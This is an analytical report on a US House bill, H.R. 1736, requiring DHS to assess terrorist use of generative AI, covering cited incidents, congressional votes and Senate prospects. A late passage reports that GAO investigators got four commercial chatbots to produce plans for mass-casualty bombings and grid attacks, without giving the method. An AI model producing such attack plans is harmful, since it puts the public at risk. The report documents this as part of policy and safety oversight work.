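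The Houthis' use of Claude shows that a designated terrorist group wanted AI's help with weapons. It is weak evidence of what a small cell could achieve, because the Houthis control much of northern Yemen and had missiles long before they used AI.

Two Americans who carried out bombings in 2025 had also consulted AI. On 1 January, Matthew Livelsberger, an active-duty soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before it exploded. Police said he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack and had asked it about explosives. OpenAI said ChatGPT's answers contained warnings and information already public on the internet. The FBI treated the death as a suicide and did not call the explosion terrorism.

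The FBI did describe the attack in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May as terrorism. Guy Edward Bartkus died when he set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic. Investigators said records from an AI chat program showed that he had researched explosives. The authorities have not shown in either case that the attacker would have failed without AI, and both men could have looked for similar information elsewhere.

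The two bombings and the Yemeni case would all fall outside the bill's two required categories. The table shows how the House-passed text would apply to similar incidents if they occurred in a year that an assessment covered.

| Incident | Use of AI | Would DHS have to analyze it? |
|---|---|---|
| News Harvest newscasts | Making propaganda | Yes, even if a supporter acted alone |
| Al-Shabaab's messages | Translating propaganda | Yes |
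| Al-Qaeda affiliate's workshop | Teaching AI skills | Probably only if participants used or tried to use AI for propaganda or recruitment |
| Scientists blocked by Anthropic | Research with possible weapons uses | Unclear, because their purpose is unknown |
| Cell in northern Yemen | Software for conventional weapons | No |
| Las Vegas explosion | Planning and questions about explosives | No |
| Palm Springs bombing | Research on explosives | No |

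### How serious could the threat become?

Sceptics can point out that the known uses are ordinary. Although chatbots have been widely available since late 2022, researchers have mostly found graphics, newscasts and translations, which ISIS and its supporters could already produce. The Soufan Center noted that while some terrorist groups were adopting new technologies, others were moving in the opposite direction. Someone who plans to drive a truck into a crowd also has little need for AI. At the March 2025 hearing, Pfluger himself quoted Wray's view that the greatest terrorist threat to the United States comes from lone actors or small cells who mostly use "easily accessible weapons."

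Context quoted Rita Katz, founder of SITE Intelligence Group, as writing in 2024 that it was hard to overstate "what a gift AI is for terrorists," because their communities depend on media.

The more serious argument now concerns AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Hadley has described terrorists' current use of AI as speeding up what they already did, but in September 2025 he told Newsweek that within months a terrorist might be able to have an agent find and buy bomb-making materials. He also said agents could do work that would otherwise take hundreds of hours. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher in Omaha, told the magazine that agents could also spread propaganda faster and tailor it to different audiences.

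Gartenstein-Ross told the subcommittee that terrorists first used social media, encryption and drones crudely, then improved with practice. On this view, the clumsy newscasts of 2024 are consistent with the early stage of a serious threat.

Cybercrime provides the best evidence for that side. In most of the hacking operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, AI carried out or coordinated the work, while people chose the targets and reviewed what it stole. Individuals ran campaigns that a year earlier would have needed many skilled operators. The hackers were spies, criminals and political activists rather than known terrorist groups, but GNET argued in June 2026 that such skills are already spreading. Some people belong to both criminal and extremist communities, and developers now market AI tools for harassment and extortion directly to extremists.

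Warnings about AI agents are more credible for hacking and online harassment than for bombings, which still require a person to build the device and get it to the target.

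## Passage in the House and prospects in the Senate

The House passed the bill with no member on record against it, despite doubts about the evidence. The bill then stalled in a Senate committee.

### From introduction to the floor

Pfluger introduced the bill on 27 February 2025 with two fellow Republicans, Michael Guest and Gabe Evans. The official U.S. Congress record lists one later cosponsor, Pablo José Hernández, Puerto Rico's representative in the House and the only Democrat among the four.

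Pfluger's subcommittee took up the bill on 25 March along with nine others. Democrats had introduced four of the ten, including one by Hernández on oversight of DHS intelligence work, according to the U.S. Congress agenda. Considering bills from both parties together gives members of each party a reason not to block the other's bills. The subcommittee sent Pfluger's bill to the full committee by voice vote.

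The full committee approved the bill 21–0 on 3 September, after adopting Pfluger's substitute. This is the only vote on the bill for which there is a count. The only other amendment shown in the U.S. Congress report on the bill is a matching change to the title, and no member added dissenting views. The committee filed its report on 12 November, and the House passed the bill a week later.

### Suspension of the rules

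On 19 November, Guest moved to "suspend the rules and pass the bill," a procedure the House uses for most uncontroversial legislation. It limits debate to 40 minutes and bars amendments from the floor, but the motion itself can include changes, and Guest's included the committee's substitute. A bill considered this way needs the votes of two-thirds of the members voting, instead of a simple majority, to pass.

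House leaders like suspension of the rules because it is quick. It skips the separate resolution that the House normally adopts to set the terms of debate on a disputed bill. But just over a third of those voting can defeat a bill under suspension, so leaders seldom use it for anything they expect the other party to fight. Adams (2025), in *Legislation to Monitor AI Threats Up for House Vote*, reported that the House was expected to pass Pfluger's bill that day.

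The House took up the bill between one on terrorist threats from Syria and one on school security. Guest and Dan Goldman managed the time for their parties on all three. Between about 12:20 and 12:30 p.m., according to time marks in the Congressional Record, members finished the Syria bill, debated and passed Pfluger's bill, and began the school bill, so they used only a fraction of the 40 minutes allowed for debate on Pfluger's bill.

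Guest told members that ISIS and al-Qaeda had already used generative AI "in sophisticated ways" to make propaganda. He also said the bill would expand information sharing. Goldman credited AI with medical breakthroughs and faster work but warned of discriminatory algorithms and deepfakes. He called the bill "commonsense" and said it would help DHS get ahead of terrorist threats.

Pfluger, who gave the longest speech, said that Congress now knew "without a doubt" that terrorist organizations had integrated generative AI into their operations. He credited his subcommittee's March hearing with findings that are not in its transcript. He argued more convincingly that the government should prepare for new terrorist methods before the threats materialize, which would justify a study even if the evidence so far is thin.

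None of the three speakers mentioned chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Goldman said the assessments would cover plotting attacks, which the bill does not list. This may have been a loose paraphrase of the clause on CBRN weapons. A member who relied on the debate would have expected a report on attack planning and might not have known about the weapons analysis.

### Was the vote unanimous?

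The House passed the bill by voice vote, in which members call out "aye" or "no" and the presiding officer judges which side has won. Nobody counts the votes or records names, so the result doesn't show how many members took part or whether any opposed the bill.

Rep. August Pfluger's office called the vote unanimous in *PASSED*, a press release issued that day, and press coverage such as Texas Scorecard's *Legislation to Combat AI Threats by Terrorists Unanimously Passes US House* repeated the claim. The official account is only that two-thirds were in favor. Still, nobody spoke against the bill or asked for a recorded vote, which any opponent could have done. Together with the committee's 21–0 vote, this is good evidence of broad support, but it does not show that every member of the House supported the bill.

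The House's Republican leaders praised the bill in Pfluger's release, which quoted Speaker Mike Johnson, Majority Leader Steve Scalise and Majority Whip Tom Emmer. Johnson, who is from Louisiana, connected the bill to the New Orleans attack. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, urged the Senate to send it to President Trump.

### The Senate companion

The Senate referred H.R. 1736 to its Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs the day after the House vote. Almost seven months later, on 11 June 2026, Senator Rick Scott of Florida introduced S. 4762 with Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, and it went to the same committee. As of 10 September, LegiScan, using U.S. Congress data, listed three sponsors for S. 4762, all Republicans, although House Democrats had supported H.R. 1736.

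The Senate text may have been ready much earlier. The draft that Scott's office posted is headed "1st Session," and that session ended in January 2026. The draft would create the same duties as the House-passed bill, with the same deadlines and the same two kinds of incident. It moves the definitions to the front and tidies some of the wording, but it keeps the faulty definition of a foreign terrorist organization and a typing error, "entitles" for "entities."

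The Senate draft's more precise wording in one passage could change what DHS must share with fusion centers. The House bill would have DHS share "such information" with them, a phrase that could include DHS's own information. The Senate draft specifies the information that the fusion centers gathered. Read literally, it would require DHS to share the centers' own findings among them, but let the department decide whether to share anything else. Nothing in Scott's announcement suggests that he intended this.

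Scott argued that America's enemies also know how to use AI and that it is "naïve to think only well-intentioned Americans are using it." He also said the country has "the resources and the manpower" to counter these threats. That claim is harder to make about DHS, whose intelligence office lost about half its staff in 2025.

Lummis aimed her argument at colleagues who worry about holding back AI. She said the United States should lead in the technology, and she accurately described the bill as a way to understand the terrorist threat "without limiting the innovation" behind that lead.

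The announcement from Senator Rick Scott's office repeated Pfluger's account of the March 2025 hearing and his point about AI workshops, but gave no new example of terrorists using AI. It described the bill as covering groups that use AI to "plan potential attacks," much as Goldman had.

S. 4762 is a bill senators can sponsor themselves, but it is not a faster route to enactment. The House has already passed H.R. 1736, so that bill would go straight to the president if the Senate passed it unchanged. The House would have to vote again if the Senate passed S. 4762 instead or amended H.R. 1736 in any way, even to correct the faulty definition.

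### A Congress divided over AI

By September 2026, AI companies were warning of national security risks from their most advanced models, but Congress could not agree on a response. Trump called the issue a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that several bipartisan safety bills were circulating but none seemed to have enough support to advance.

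The table compares three of those bills with Pfluger's.

| Sponsors | Main requirement | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) | Public safety frameworks for advanced AI; a three-year block on state laws about AI development | Large AI developers |
| Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D) | A federal program to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control | Energy Department |
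| Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) | A "kill switch" in powerful models; new power for DHS to order shutdowns | AI developers and DHS |
| August Pfluger (R), with Rick Scott (R) in the Senate | Annual assessments of terrorists' use of generative AI | DHS |

The main disputes were about how strict the rules for companies should be and whether federal law should override state law. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed both a light-touch approach and overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, said the committee was working on AI legislation but questioned whether the two parties could agree. Pfluger's bill does not address either issue, and Johnson supported it while opposing restrictions on companies.

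The stalemate can still hurt the bill by using up time and attention. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect an AI bill to get a vote in the September work period, citing the tight schedule and other priorities. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

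A lack of floor time cannot fully explain why the bill sat in committee for most of a year, because the Senate can pass a minor bill in a few minutes if no senator objects. The committee would first have to approve the bill or agree to release it, and by September it had done neither.

### What could still happen by 3 January

Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first. The quickest way for the Senate to pass H.R. 1736 would be by unanimous consent. Senate leaders would ask every office whether it objected and, if none did, take the bill out of committee and pass it without a recorded vote. A single senator could block this by objecting, whether because they disliked the bill or because they wanted to bargain over something else.

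The committee could also approve the bill in the usual way, but it would have to schedule a meeting in the last weeks of the session, and the full Senate would still have to pass the bill.

The other possibility is to attach the text to a larger bill that Congress is likely to pass. The usual choice is the annual defense authorization, which sets military policy and spending levels. The House passed its version 216–212 in July 2026 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). *Pfluger Secures Big Wins in Defense Bill*, from the Office of Rep. August Pfluger, lists a dozen of his provisions in that version. The AI terrorism bill is not among them, and he would very likely have listed it if he had secured its inclusion.

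Other members have tried to use the defense bill this way. A House Armed Services Committee list of proposed amendments includes a cybersecurity bill that the Homeland Security Committee considered at the same September 2025 meeting as H.R. 1736. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*, Michael Baumgartner of Washington proposed an AI risk assessment led by the State Department. His amendment uses the same phrase as Pfluger's bill, "not well understood," to describe the challenges posed by generative AI. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* also lists a proposed report on AI-powered attacks and scams against the military.

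A short reporting requirement like the one in H.R. 1736 fits easily into a larger bill that already contains dozens of them. House and Senate negotiators can also add text that was in neither chamber's version. But they would need a reason to choose H.R. 1736 over many other bills, and because no Senate committee has acted on it, its supporters have little to cite in its favor.

The bill would cost little, has support from both parties in the House and would impose no rules on companies, so few senators have an obvious reason to block it. But there is little sign that any senator has made it a priority. It probably won't pass by 3 January unless it is part of a year-end package.

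### Starting again in the next Congress

If the bill dies, a member could reintroduce the same text in January, but the 2025 House vote would no longer count and both chambers would have to pass the new bill. The first version took almost nine months to get through the House. A new one could move faster because the text is now settled and House leaders could bring it up under suspension of the rules without waiting for a committee.

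*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that Democrats will control both chambers. Republicans will therefore lose the chairmanship of the House subcommittee where the bill began. That should not stop the bill, since Democrats supported it in committee and on the floor. A Democratic cosponsor in the Senate would help, because Democratic chairs will decide which bills to take up.

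The most important of them for this bill will be Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, the next chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. She has already asked the GAO to investigate how people could use commercial AI maliciously. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reported that GAO investigators got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce plans for terrorist attacks in the United States. Two of the chatbots planned bombings meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two planned attacks on the electrical grid with drones or firearms. Each chatbot took less than 12 hours.

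The GAO called the misuse of AI a growing risk to national and economic security. Its tests show how chatbots responded to investigators in the spring of 2026, but not that terrorists have obtained plans from chatbots or could carry them out. H.R. 1736 would have DHS look for actual cases, which could complement the GAO's tests.

Hassan plans to devote one of her first hearings to AI risks and ways to improve safety. This could give Pfluger's bill a chance to advance, but she may want more than a study. She said Congress needs to "act now," and she obtained the GAO's findings without passing a law.

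Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that many members of the new Congress want heavy regulation of AI, but that their bills would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. The administration is much less likely to veto a reporting requirement for DHS. Democrats could pass the requirement as a standalone bill or include it in a larger one, although the larger bill might be vetoed.

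The list of incidents that DHS must analyze leaves out attacks like those the chatbots produced plans for in the GAO's tests, so Hassan would have good reason to expand it if she takes up the bill.
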